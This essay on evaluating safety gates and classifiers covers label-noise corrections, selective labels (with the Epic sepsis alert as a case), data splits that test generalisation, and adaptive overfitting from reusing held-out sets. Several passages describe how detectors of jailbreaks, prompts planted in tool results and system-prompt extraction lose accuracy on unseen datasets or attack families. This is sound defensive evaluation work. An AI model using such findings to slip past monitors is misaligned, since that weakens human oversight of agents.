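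Published corrections have run into this problem. In the catalogue study, one dataset had only three human-labelled titles from outside the catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the judge's reported rate is below its estimated false-alarm rate of 3.2%. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction shrank a difference between two experimental conditions from 11 points to 3, with an interval from −15 to +20. The correction also fails when a judge never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei point out that this happens with the pass mark that failed none of the 100 conversations, where a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1 make the formula 0 divided by 0.

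The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the test cases as on the human-labelled ones. Lee and colleagues show that if this is true, the correction works even when the two sets contain different proportions of bad cases. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the assumption can fail badly. He had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions and computed its Youden index, which equals sensitivity + specificity − 1 and is 0 for a useless judge. The index was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. When he applied one set of error rates to both models, the corrected results could show, with apparent confidence, that the better model was the worse one. An alternative called prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to reduce their sampling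 error. It performed better with weak judges in his simulations, but it generally needs fresh human labels for each model.

Gates are especially prone to this failure because the bad actions a gate allows are the ones it misclassified, and a judge that resembles the gate will tend to miss them too. If the judge's sensitivity is 90% on the human-labelled set but 30% on the bad actions the gate allowed, it flags 5.25% of all allowed actions, and the corrected estimate is 0.3% when the true rate is 1%. The human-labelled sample should therefore come from actions the gate allowed.

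### The gate decides which outcomes anyone sees

In daily use, the shop often learns whether a refund was proper only after agreeing to it, when the customer sends the item back and the warehouse finds either the headphones or a brick in the parcel. If the gate blocks the refund, the customer may never send the parcel. In the earlier example, the gate blocked 288 of 10,000 refunds, 90 of them improper and 198 proper, and the shop would not be able to tell from its records which were which.

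If the team fills this gap by recording every blocked refund as improper, the false-alarm rate becomes zero by definition. The measured miss rate also falls, from 10% to 3.4%, because the 10 misses are now divided by 298 refunds recorded as improper. A new gate tuned on these records will learn to repeat the old gate's false alarms and score well for doing so.

This is the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues studied in 2017. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains it with bail decisions, where a court can't learn whether a defendant would miss the trial unless a judge releases that defendant. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as Y = Z × Y\*, where Y\* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if the decision allowed anyone to observe it and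 0 if not. A recorded zero can therefore mean either that nothing bad happened or that nobody could observe the outcome.

In medicine, the gap is often on the other side, because doctors mainly investigate the people whom a test flags. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they learn little about cancers below it. This is called verification bias. The shop would have the same problem if its employees reviewed only blocked refunds. They would find 90 improper and 198 proper ones, which gives a miss rate of 0 out of 90 and a false-alarm rate of 198 out of 198. Both rates would be meaningless, and only the precision, 31%, would be correct.

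A random audit solves this by giving every case a known chance of a full investigation, whatever the gate decided. Each audited case then counts for one divided by that chance:

estimated miss rate = [sum of 1/πᵢ over audited improper cases that the gate allowed] / [sum of 1/πᵢ over all audited improper cases]

Here πᵢ is case i's chance of being audited. A case with a 10% chance counts ten times if it is audited and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once.

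Suppose the shop audits half of the 288 blocked refunds and a tenth of the 9,712 allowed ones. On average, it finds 45 of the 90 improper refunds the gate blocked and 1 of the 10 the gate allowed. The unweighted miss rate is 1 in 46, or about 2%, while the weighted rate is 10 / (90 + 10), the correct 10%. The same calculation on the proper refunds gives the false-alarm rate.

That result depends on finding exactly one miss, though. The audit has a 35% chance of finding none of the ten, which would make the estimated miss rate zero. If it finds two, the estimate is about 18%. The shop can improve the estimate by auditing half of the allowed refunds that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and 5% of the rest. The weights correct for the unequal chances of being audited, but a single miss among the lower-scoring refunds would then count as 20.

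Every case must have some chance of being labelled. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that standard corrections assume this, but that it is rarely true when people make the selection, because they always decide the same way on some cases that look clear to them. If nobody ever audits blocked refunds above $1,000, weighting the audited cases cannot show how many of those refunds were proper.

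Medical researchers usually can't assign biopsies at random, so Begg and Greenes proposed a correction in 1983. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* explains that the correction takes the share of diseased people among verified patients with a given test result and applies it to unverified patients with the same result. For the shop, 1 improper refund among the 971 allowed refunds that were audited gives an estimate of 10 among all 9,712 allowed refunds, the same as weighting does.

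The method assumes that, among patients with the same test result and recorded characteristics, the choice of whom to verify is unrelated to who is ill. Choosing cases on a hunch violates this assumption. If the shop's employees pick 971 allowed refunds because something about them looks odd, they might find 8 of the 10 improper ones. Scaling up would then give 80 misses and a miss rate of 47%. Such corrections are also inadequate when a study contains few false negatives, according to the PSA paper.

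With some gates, auditors can't let blocked actions go ahead. For example, nobody should run a random tenth of the commands that a gate blocked as destructive. An auditor can instead run them in a disposable copy of the system or judge them from the record, but judging from the record has the same problems as other human labelling.

### The Epic sepsis alert

A well-known example of these problems is a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical records software, sells the model to hospitals and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In a study published in 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

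Most of the dispute was about labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh said the developers had built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Under those labels, sepsis that nobody noticed could not count as a miss. His team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition.

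Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then asked what the model contributed before clinicians had acted. They scored it on 77,582 hospital stays in three ways:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
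| Also before the first order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model does no better than guessing. Antibiotics were among its inputs, so much of its apparent skill probably came from clinicians' own suspicions. Part of the drop occurs because predicting earlier is harder for any model. The score of a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic responded, according to the trade outlet Becker's, that several organisations had studied the model in other workflows and published positive effects on patients.

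Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. They tested the new version on 227,091 visits at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. The small drop suggests that the new version depends much less on what clinicians already suspect. False alarms remain common, as only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis at thresholds that caught 60% of cases.

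The alert may still have influenced its own labels. The study's definition of sepsis requires that clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, and clinicians at these hospitals could see the alerts. An alert that prompts those orders can help a patient meet the definition, and the alert is then counted as correct. Recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small.

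Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided this problem by using data from a period when the second version ran silently and clinicians saw no alerts. When they evaluated the model per patient, the AUC was 0.86. This method uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis but the highest score of the entire stay for everyone else, so the outcome determines which score counts. When they instead checked predictions throughout each stay for whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and about 4% of alerts were right.

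Even the onset time in the label is open to question. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the onset of sepsis under the standard definition. The successful alerts in the silent test came a median of 2 hours before that time. They count as early warnings in the test, but many would have come too late by those clinicians' judgement.

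## How should cases be divided so that a test shows generalisation?

Even when the labels are correct and the test cases untouched, the way cases are split determines which new cases a held-out score applies to. If the shop's team randomly splits its labelled refunds into a tuning set and a held-out set, most held-out refunds will be closely related to some in the tuning set, such as another request from the same customer or the same scam in slightly different words. The score then shows how well the gate handles new refunds that are related to those in the tuning set. To measure how well it handles unrelated ones, the team has to keep related refunds on the same side of the split.

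### What each split can support

| What stays together on one side | What a good held-out score supports |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random split, case by case) | The gate handles more cases from the same mix of customers, scams and weeks |
| All cases from one customer or conversation | It handles customers who are absent from the tuning set |
| All versions of one template, or a cluster of near-duplicates | It handles requests that do not reword a tuning case |
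| All cases up to a date (for tuning) and all later ones (for testing) | A gate tuned on the past handles what came next |
| All cases from one data source | It handles requests that somebody else collected, worded and formatted |
| All attacks of one family | It handles a kind of trick that is absent from the tuning set |
| All cases under one policy text | It follows a policy that played no part in tuning |

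One conversation can produce several cases, because an agent may retry with a different amount or reason after the gate blocks its proposal. Splitting by conversation keeps those attempts in the same set.

Splitting cases by time imitates deployment most closely. With a random split, the gate can learn about a scam from November's cases and then score well on October's, but a deployed gate can't learn from future cases. However, customers, products and scams all change over the same months, so a low score on the later cases doesn't show which change caused it. If little changed in the test month, the score is weak evidence of how the gate will perform in a month when something does change.

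### Paraphrases on both sides

Suppose the shop's collection includes 400 messages meant to talk the agent into an improper refund, ten paraphrases of each of 40 scripts. After tuning, the gate blocks every message whose script was in the tuning set and half of the messages from other scripts.

If the team holds out a fifth of the messages at random, a held-out message has an unfamiliar script only if its nine paraphrases are all held out too. The chance of that is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million, so the measured miss rate is practically zero. If the team holds out eight whole scripts instead, the expected miss rate is 50%.

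Much less duplication than this can distort a test. With k versions of each case and a share t held out, the chance that a held-out case has no relative in the tuning set is roughly

t^(k−1)

If each message has only two versions and a random split holds out a fifth of all messages, there is a 20% chance that a held-out message's other version is also held out, which makes its script new to the gate. A gate that misses half of the messages from new scripts and catches all the others would then have a miss rate of only 10% on the random split.

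The low figure is accurate if next month's fraudsters copy the same 40 scripts from a forum, because the gate will stop nearly all of them. But the figure isn't evidence about scripts that nobody has used yet.

Published collections contain this kind of repetition. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training), describes a released attack set whose prompts all make the same underlying harmful request and differ mainly in the string added at the end. A random split of that set would mostly test whether a detector recognises that request again. The study therefore built a replacement with 850 different requests and removed duplicates within its datasets and overlaps between the calibration and evaluation sets.

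A team can estimate how much leakage inflates its scores by splitting the same data in two ways. In *Gate AI*, a vendor's preprint about its own detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) run cross-validation once with a random split by row and once with near-duplicates kept in the same fold. They attribute the difference in F1 to leakage, though their headline scores come from the random split. They count two texts as near-duplicates if their Jaccard similarity is at least about 0.8. Jaccard similarity here is the number of distinct five-character strings that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either.

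That measure finds copies with small edits but misses real paraphrases. "I never got my parcel, refund me" and "My package didn't arrive, I want my money back" share almost no five-character strings. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that their grouping would miss heavily paraphrased or translated copies. A small difference between the two splits can therefore mean either that the data contain few duplicates or that the method missed them.

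Grouping cases by content is more reliable. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which builds tests for gates on agents' tool calls, gives each case a key made up of the policy limit at stake, the proposed operation, the arguments that decide the answer and the label. Cases with the same key can't appear on both sides of the split. The shop could build its keys from the rule that a refund breaks and the facts in the order record that show the breach. If a language model writes paraphrases for the test, the team should record which original each one came from.

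### Leaving out a whole dataset

Cases collected by the same people can also be similar in length, layout or phrasing, even when no two are paraphrases. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much a detector of malicious prompts benefits from training on other cases from the dataset used to test it.

He pooled 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious ones include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, instructions planted in emails or tool results, and attempts to extract a secret password. His detector was a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on a language model's internal activations. He ran each prompt through Llama 3.1 8B, recorded the last layer's 4,096 activations at the end of the user's message, and fitted a logistic regression on them to score how likely the prompt was to be malicious.

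He proposes leave-one-dataset-out for this field, adapting an older protocol in machine learning. Two of the 18 datasets came from the same password game, so he merged them, which left 17. For each of the 17, he trained a new probe on the other 16 and scored it on the one left out. He then pooled the predictions from all 17 rounds and computed a single AUC.

Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996, and the official test portions of six datasets gave 0.997. When each dataset was left out in turn, the AUC fell to 0.912, and the share of malicious-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Part of that rise could come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes, which may not be on the same scale.

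Accuracies for single datasets avoid the pooling problem, although they depend on a fixed threshold of 0.5:

| Dataset | Accuracy on ordinary test cases | Accuracy with the dataset left out | Gap in points | Number of ordinary test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 | 10,000 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 | 27,728 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 | 5,000 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 | 4,000 |
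| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 | 116 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 | 2,060 |

The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples of it, so small gaps mean little. Large gaps would matter to anyone running such a gate. Enron contains only ordinary business email, so every error on it is a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate rises from 0.8% to 17.4% when the data is held out. On SafeGuard, held-out accuracy was hardly lower.

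The results also varied unpredictably around the average. The probe caught 43% of HarmBench's harmful requests when HarmBench was left out, and 99% of the instructions planted in InjecAgent's tool results when InjecAgent was left out. In the same InjecAgent test, a probe on the smaller model Qwen 3.5 2B caught none of the planted instructions.

All four language models Fomin compared had an AUC above 0.99 in cross-validation. On left-out datasets, the AUC fell to 0.920 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.912 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.845 for Qwen 3.5 4B and 0.829 for Qwen 3.5 2B. He reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points. For every model except Llama, he used the layer that did best on the left-out datasets, so those models' gaps are, if anything, too small.

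*When Benchmarks Lie* is a workshop paper by a single author at Zenity, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the weaknesses of existing detectors. The abstract on the workshop's page describes an earlier version, which reported only the 8.4-point gap and did not compare the four models. The similar results across the four models make it less likely that the gap is specific to Llama, but all four were tested on the same 17 datasets.

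### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. Together, these 11 datasets supply 61% of the prompts. A model can classify all of those prompts correctly by identifying which dataset each came from, without having learned anything about attacks.

The datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a classifier to do this, and it was right 89.1% of the time on the raw activations that his main probe uses. It was right 96.6% of the time on a recoded version in which only a few of many features are active at once. Based on the dataset sizes and label proportions he gives, a gate that only identified the dataset and answered with its more common label would get about 90% of the prompts right. That strategy no longer works on a dataset that is left out of training.

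To see whether this shortcut alone explains the gap, he looked at the mixed datasets separately. He excluded BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, and found that the accuracy gap on the other five averaged 12.5 points and ranged from 3.4 to 22.2. Identifying the dataset can't explain a gap there. Half of the prompts in Jayavibhav are malicious, for example, so a gate that used only the dataset's identity would be right half the time. The probe reached 94.5% accuracy on Jayavibhav after training on other prompts from it, and 69.1% without them. It had evidently learned something about how malicious and harmless prompts differ in that dataset.

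Attempts to remove the shortcuts had little effect. Of the 50 most influential recoded features, 14 lost at least half of their weight or changed sign when one of the datasets was left out. Deleting all 14 changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points. Seven other remedies, such as giving the datasets different weights, changed the left-out accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Some of the gap probably arises because leaving out a dataset also removes real examples of an attack, and a probe with no examples of an attack will recognise it less well even if it uses no shortcuts.

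A left-out dataset may also be less new than it looks. Goehausen and Sousa point out that public collections such as Deepset, SafeGuard and BIPIA are almost certainly in the training text of modern language models. A company that buys a finished detector also can't leave any data out, because the vendor has already done the tuning. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) addresses this for detectors of planted instructions by directly measuring the overlap between training and test data.

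### Leaving out a family of attacks

Fomin also left whole categories out of training. Accuracy on direct harmful requests fell from 71.1% with one dataset left out to 44.6% with both left out, so training on either dataset had helped the probe classify the other. For jailbreaks and planted instructions, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by at most one more percentage point, so the datasets in those categories evidently had little in common that the probe could use. A category name such as "jailbreak" is therefore a poor guide to which cases a gate will treat as similar.

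In some tests, the system handles unfamiliar families without difficulty. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector of attempts to extract an AI system's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families is left out of training in turn, the detector catches between 99.9% and 100% of the unseen family with no false alarms. This is good evidence that the four families share something the detector can recognise. However, the harmless prompts were split at random between training and test sets in every round. The test therefore gives no evidence about harmless prompts from other sources, and some incidental difference between these harmless prompts and all four attack sets could have produced the same result.

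### New policies

A gate that reads its policy along with the case must handle new policies as well as new cases. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this for images with PolicyShiftBench, a benchmark of 2,000 cases built from 265 images and 28 policies. Each case combines an image with seven policies, one for each kind of risk, and the guard should block the image if it breaks any of them. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a toy weapon, and written rules turned the majority answers into labels.

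Half of the cases use 16 policies that also appear in the training data for the team's own guards, and the other half use 12 held-out policies. For example, a social media policy in the familiar half allows violence in films and games, while a journalism policy in the held-out half blocks it. Neither half contains any of the training images.

In the data Song and colleagues use, nearly every image appears both in cases the guard should block and in cases it should allow. They pair cases that have the same image but different policies, so that the correct decision is reversed, and a guard gets credit only if it is right both times. A guard that judges only the image scores zero on these pairs. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, an existing guard model, had an average F1 of 59.2 but a pair score of only 3.2%. Testers also write such contrasting pairs by hand.

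| | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, held-out policies | Pair score, familiar | Pair score, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3% | 69.9% | 73.8% | 70.4% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 86.6% | 61.1% | 79.0% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.1% | 78.3% | 45.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 68.9% | 42.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.1% | 53.5% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
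| People | 88.0% | 90.0% | – | – |

The first two rows are the team's own guards, and both lose accuracy on the held-out policies. Unfamiliar policies may not explain the whole loss, because the two halves also contain different kinds of cases. Nudity is the main subject of 386 of the 1,000 familiar cases but only 66 of the held-out ones, while cultural and religious content is the main subject of 92 familiar cases and 255 held-out ones. Scores for Gemini, GPT and Claude also differ between the halves, even though the team didn't train those models on either.

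Across the 19 models that the team tested but did not train, the change in accuracy ranged from a 17-point fall to an 8-point rise. The larger guard's 16-point fall is just inside that range, and the smaller guard's 26-point fall is well outside it. So the evidence that training on familiar policies left a weakness is strong for the smaller guard and weaker for the larger one, whose pair score hardly changed. The larger guard's base model is not a useful comparison because it was right only 54.5% of the time on the familiar half, where guessing gives 50%, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

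### New scenarios under the same kinds of rule

Shang and colleagues, at AWS, found that their guard performed almost the same on familiar and held-out domains. The guard uses a written policy to decide whether an agent may make a particular tool call, such as a transfer when the policy limits transfers to $500. They trained it on cases from simulated business scenarios and tested it on other scenarios, some from groups represented in the training data ("in-domain") and some from groups absent from it ("out-of-domain").

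The trained guard let a violation through in 44 of 535 violating in-domain episodes (8.2%) and 12 of 152 violating out-of-domain episodes (7.9%). It wrongly blocked something in 7.5% of compliant in-domain episodes and 5.9% of compliant out-of-domain ones. Because the out-of-domain test had only 152 violating episodes, the true out-of-domain miss rate could still be about 5 points higher or lower than the in-domain rate.

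The effect of training is more informative than the final rates. Training cut the miss rate from 19.6% to 8.2% in-domain and from 17.1% to 7.9% out-of-domain, and it raised false alarms by about 4 percentage points in both. What the guard learned therefore carried over to the new scenarios.

Shang and colleagues formed the groups by removing the number at the end of each scenario's name, and they warn that groups formed this way may not be different kinds of business. Both sides of the split also use the same simulated environment, ten policy families and templates for writing policies. The result supports the claim that the guard can apply familiar kinds of rule in new scenarios but, as they acknowledge, doesn't establish that it can handle new kinds of rule or a different deployment.

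The guard was also tested on VIOLA, a benchmark from another source with 114 recorded runs of multi-agent systems. It missed 18 of the 96 violating runs and blocked 12 of the 18 compliant ones. Runs average about 15 calls, and a single false alarm blocks the whole run, which partly explains why so many compliant runs were blocked. Training had reduced the misses from 26 to 18 but added one false alarm. The false-alarm rate is very uncertain with so few compliant runs, but the guard clearly did worse here than in the simulated scenarios.

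### Choosing a split that matches the claim

Leaving out a whole source can make a test harder than deployment. Fomin's probes had to handle emails, quiz-like questions and tool results in different layouts, whereas every request to the shop's gate may arrive through the same form. The shop would also tune its final gate on all its sources, including the one left out of the test. If a new scam appeared, employees would probably label some examples within days, and the shop could then tune the gate on those too.

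The method can also be too lenient. Fomin notes that it understates the gap when the datasets were made in similar ways, and that the error can go in either direction when they are unlike live traffic. It also does not include attackers who adapt to the gate. A left-out score is therefore not a worst case. Like a random split's score, it estimates performance on a particular kind of new case, not the gate's "true" performance.

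The team should write down the claim before dividing the cases. If the claim is that the gate will catch next month's scams, the team should split the cases by time. To test the gate on new scams in particular, it should also remove later cases that repeat earlier scripts. If the shop wants to sell its gate to other shops, it needs labelled cases from several of them and should hold out one whole shop at a time. If each buyer will write its own refund policy, the held-out cases also need new policy texts. Testing new shops under an old policy and, separately, new policies at an old shop doesn't show what happens when both change together.

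If the shop expects to label examples of each new scam quickly, it can also test how the miss rate changes as those examples arrive. It leaves one scam out of the tuning set and measures the miss rate, then adds 10, 20 and 50 examples of that scam, measuring again on the remaining examples each time. The result shows how long customers could exploit the scam, which may matter more to the shop than the first miss rate.

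It helps to report a random split beside the harder one. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports results on an ordinary split of three pooled sources and on separate test sets from other datasets. One of those test sets consists of attacks and harmless prompts with attack-like wording, while another has no harmless prompts of that kind. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) picks each test dataset to represent one change, such as instructions hidden in a document instead of typed by the user. If a score falls on only one of these sets, the team has some idea where to look for the cause. Running a second gate that was not tuned on any of the data helps show whether that set is simply harder.

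The team can also check how far live traffic differs from the tuning set by training a classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, a random split is probably a fair guide for now. If it separates them easily, the team should look at which features it relies on, because a new date format in the order record may not affect the gate, while a new product line might.

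## How often can the same held-out set be used?

A well-chosen split gives a fair score the first time a team uses it. Most teams then change the gate and run the test again. If an earlier result influenced the change, the held-out set is no longer fully independent of the gate.

Suppose the shop's engineers never open their 1,000 held-out refunds and see only the overall score after each test. They reword a sentence about gift orders, the score rises from 90.8% to 91.2%, and they keep the new wording. That is a net difference of four refunds, and with a different sample of 1,000 they might have gone back to the old wording. After many such choices, the policy text partly reflects chance features of this sample, even though nobody has read its cases. This is called adaptive overfitting.

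Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much repeated use of a test set can inflate a score. They studied machine learning competitions on Kaggle, where participants submit answers for cases with hidden labels and see their score on a public leaderboard. A participant who knows nothing about the cases can submit random yes-or-no answers many times, keep the submissions that score at least 50%, and combine them by majority vote. The kept submissions are, on average, right slightly more often than chance on those cases, and the vote adds up these small advantages. On 1,000 cases, a normal approximation puts the vote's score at about 60% after 200 random submissions and 71% after 1,000, although its expected score on fresh cases would still be 50%.

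### Counting the possible gates

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) bounds the possible overfitting from reusing a held-out set by counting how many different gates the test results could have led to.

If a team chose a gate without any information from the n held-out cases, the probability that the gate's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality. With n = 1,000, this bound is 5% when ε is 4.3 percentage points, so one use of the set gives a 95% margin of 4.3 points.

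Now suppose the team runs 20 tests, learns only "pass" or "fail" each time, and revises the gate after every answer. Each sequence of 20 answers leads to one final gate. There are 2²⁰ sequences, or about a million, so there are at most a million possible final gates. In principle, someone who knew how the team would react to every answer could list them all before anyone drew the held-out cases. The chance that at least one gate on the list has a misleading score is no greater than the sum of the individual chances. For N possible gates, this gives

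margin = √[ ln(2N / 0.05) / (2n) ]

With N = 2²⁰, the margin is 9.4 points. The team would need about 4,760 cases to bring it back to 4.3. The method is called a description-length argument because 20 bits are enough to identify which of the million gates the team ended up with.

The margin depends heavily on how much each answer reveals:

| What the team learns from 1,000 held-out cases | Possible final gates | Guaranteed margin |
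|---|---|---|
| One score, after all tuning has ended | 1 | 4.3 points |
| Pass or fail, up to 20 times, stopping at the first pass | 21 | 5.8 points |
| Pass or fail, 20 times, with a revision after each | about 10⁶ | 9.4 points |
| The exact accuracy, 20 times, with a revision after each | about 10⁶⁰ | 27 points |

The second row is so much better than the third because a team that stops at its first pass has received only "fail" results up to that point. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) explains why this matters with a thought experiment. A researcher could write the whole list of hypotheses without touching the held-out data, by pretending that each one had failed and then coming up with the next. Testing that list is therefore no riskier than testing hypotheses fixed in advance.

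These margins are worst-case bounds rather than forecasts. They allow for a team that always ends up with the gate on the list whose score is most misleading, which would take deliberate effort or very bad luck. In the earlier example of twenty equally good prompts, the winner's expected lead on 1,000 cases would be only 1.8 points.

### An experiment with meaningless data

Dwork and colleagues also simulated an analyst who reuses a held-out set in an ordinary way. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases. Each case had 10,000 random numerical attributes and a label chosen by the equivalent of a coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

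The analyst looks for attributes that correlate with the label in the training set, then checks them against the held-out set. The analyst keeps an attribute if both correlations have the same sign and are larger than one standard deviation, then selects the 500 remaining attributes with the strongest training correlations and combines them by vote, counting each in the direction of its correlation.

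This classifier had a measured accuracy of over 63% on both the training set and the held-out set, but about 50% on fresh data. About 500 of 10,000 meaningless attributes will pass the checks on both sets by chance, even though checking attributes on held-out data looks like good practice. Those attributes appear predictive in the held-out set because the analyst selected them for that. The same selection makes the two scores agree, which would normally reassure people.

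### Thresholdout

Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the team and the held-out set. The team can do whatever it likes with the tuning set but must send every question about the held-out set through the algorithm. For a question about accuracy, it works like this:

1. The operator chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, which is the number of disagreements the algorithm may report.
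2. The algorithm adds random noise to T, drawn from a Laplace distribution (symmetric around zero) with scale 2σ. The sum is the working threshold.
3. The team submits a gate. If the budget has reached zero, the algorithm refuses to answer.
4. Otherwise, it computes the gate's accuracy on both sets and draws new noise with scale 4σ. It checks whether the two accuracies differ by more than the working threshold plus this noise.
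5. If they don't, it returns the accuracy on the tuning set, with no noise added.
6. If they do, it returns the accuracy on the held-out set plus noise with scale σ. It then lowers the budget by one and draws a new working threshold.

(The paper's introduction describes the reply in step 6 as the noisy training average, but the algorithm and its proof use the held-out one.)

Suppose T is 4 points and a gate scores 95% on the tuning set. If it scores 94% on the held-out set, the team will usually see "95%" and learn only that the two scores are close. If it scores 88%, the team will see a score near 88%, and the budget falls. The noise hides the influence of any single held-out case, which makes it hard to fit a gate to individual cases.

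In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false discovery. With T set to 0.04, its reported accuracy was off by up to 4 points, as expected. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The formal guarantee requires far more held-out cases than the simulation. In the simulation, Dwork and colleagues used less noise than their proof requires, and they say the proof's values are not meant for direct use. For 100 tests, a tolerance of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of five disagreements, their formula requires about 6.9 million held-out cases. The counting argument requires about 3,650 cases for a 10-point margin after 100 pass-or-fail answers, but it covers only the final gate and provides no scores.

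Thresholdout's budget may also run out quickly when it is used for gates. Engineers write the policy while reading the tuning cases, so the tuning and held-out scores may differ often, which uses up the budget. Nakkiran and Błasiok raise the same objection for scientists who explore their data freely, and propose reporting only a yes or no instead.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, suits a team that mainly wants to know whether a new version beats the best one so far. It reports a new score only if the submission improves on the previous best by more than a fixed step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score, so a slightly worse submission gets the same score as a much worse one. A practical version sets the step to the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best on the same cases.

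With k submissions and n cases, the Ladder's worst-case error grows roughly as (log k / n)^(1/3), while with exact scores the error can grow as √(k/n). The random-vote attack has little effect on the Ladder because each new record makes the next one harder to reach. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's exact scores, but that competition had little overfitting to begin with.

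### Why reuse has done less harm than feared

That competition turned out to be typical. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by Dwork's group, had cited Kaggle as clear evidence of the danger, saying that scores on the reused test set "frequently" showed significant overfitting. Roelofs et al. (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, checked this across 120 competitions. They compared the public scores, which participants saw throughout, with scores on a separate test set that was used only once, to decide the final ranking. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting. A replication of the image benchmark ImageNet, covered in a later section, supports the same conclusion.

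One explanation is that people don't submit anything like a million unrelated models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. As with the twenty similar prompts earlier, luck inflates the highest score less when errors are shared.

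Incentives probably matter too. Kaggle's prizes depend on the final ranking, so participants have a reason not to optimize for the public score, unlike a vendor who wants to advertise a low miss rate on a public benchmark.

Recent work on tuning settings is also fairly reassuring. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they drew 30 random configurations and compared the one that did best on a validation set with the one that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated the score on every benchmark. But in 48% of the runs on CIFAR-10, an image benchmark, it did not raise the score, nearly always because both methods picked the same configuration. In 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in their main results, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation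 between runs, and the ranking of models barely changed. They conclude that researchers should report such tuning openly.

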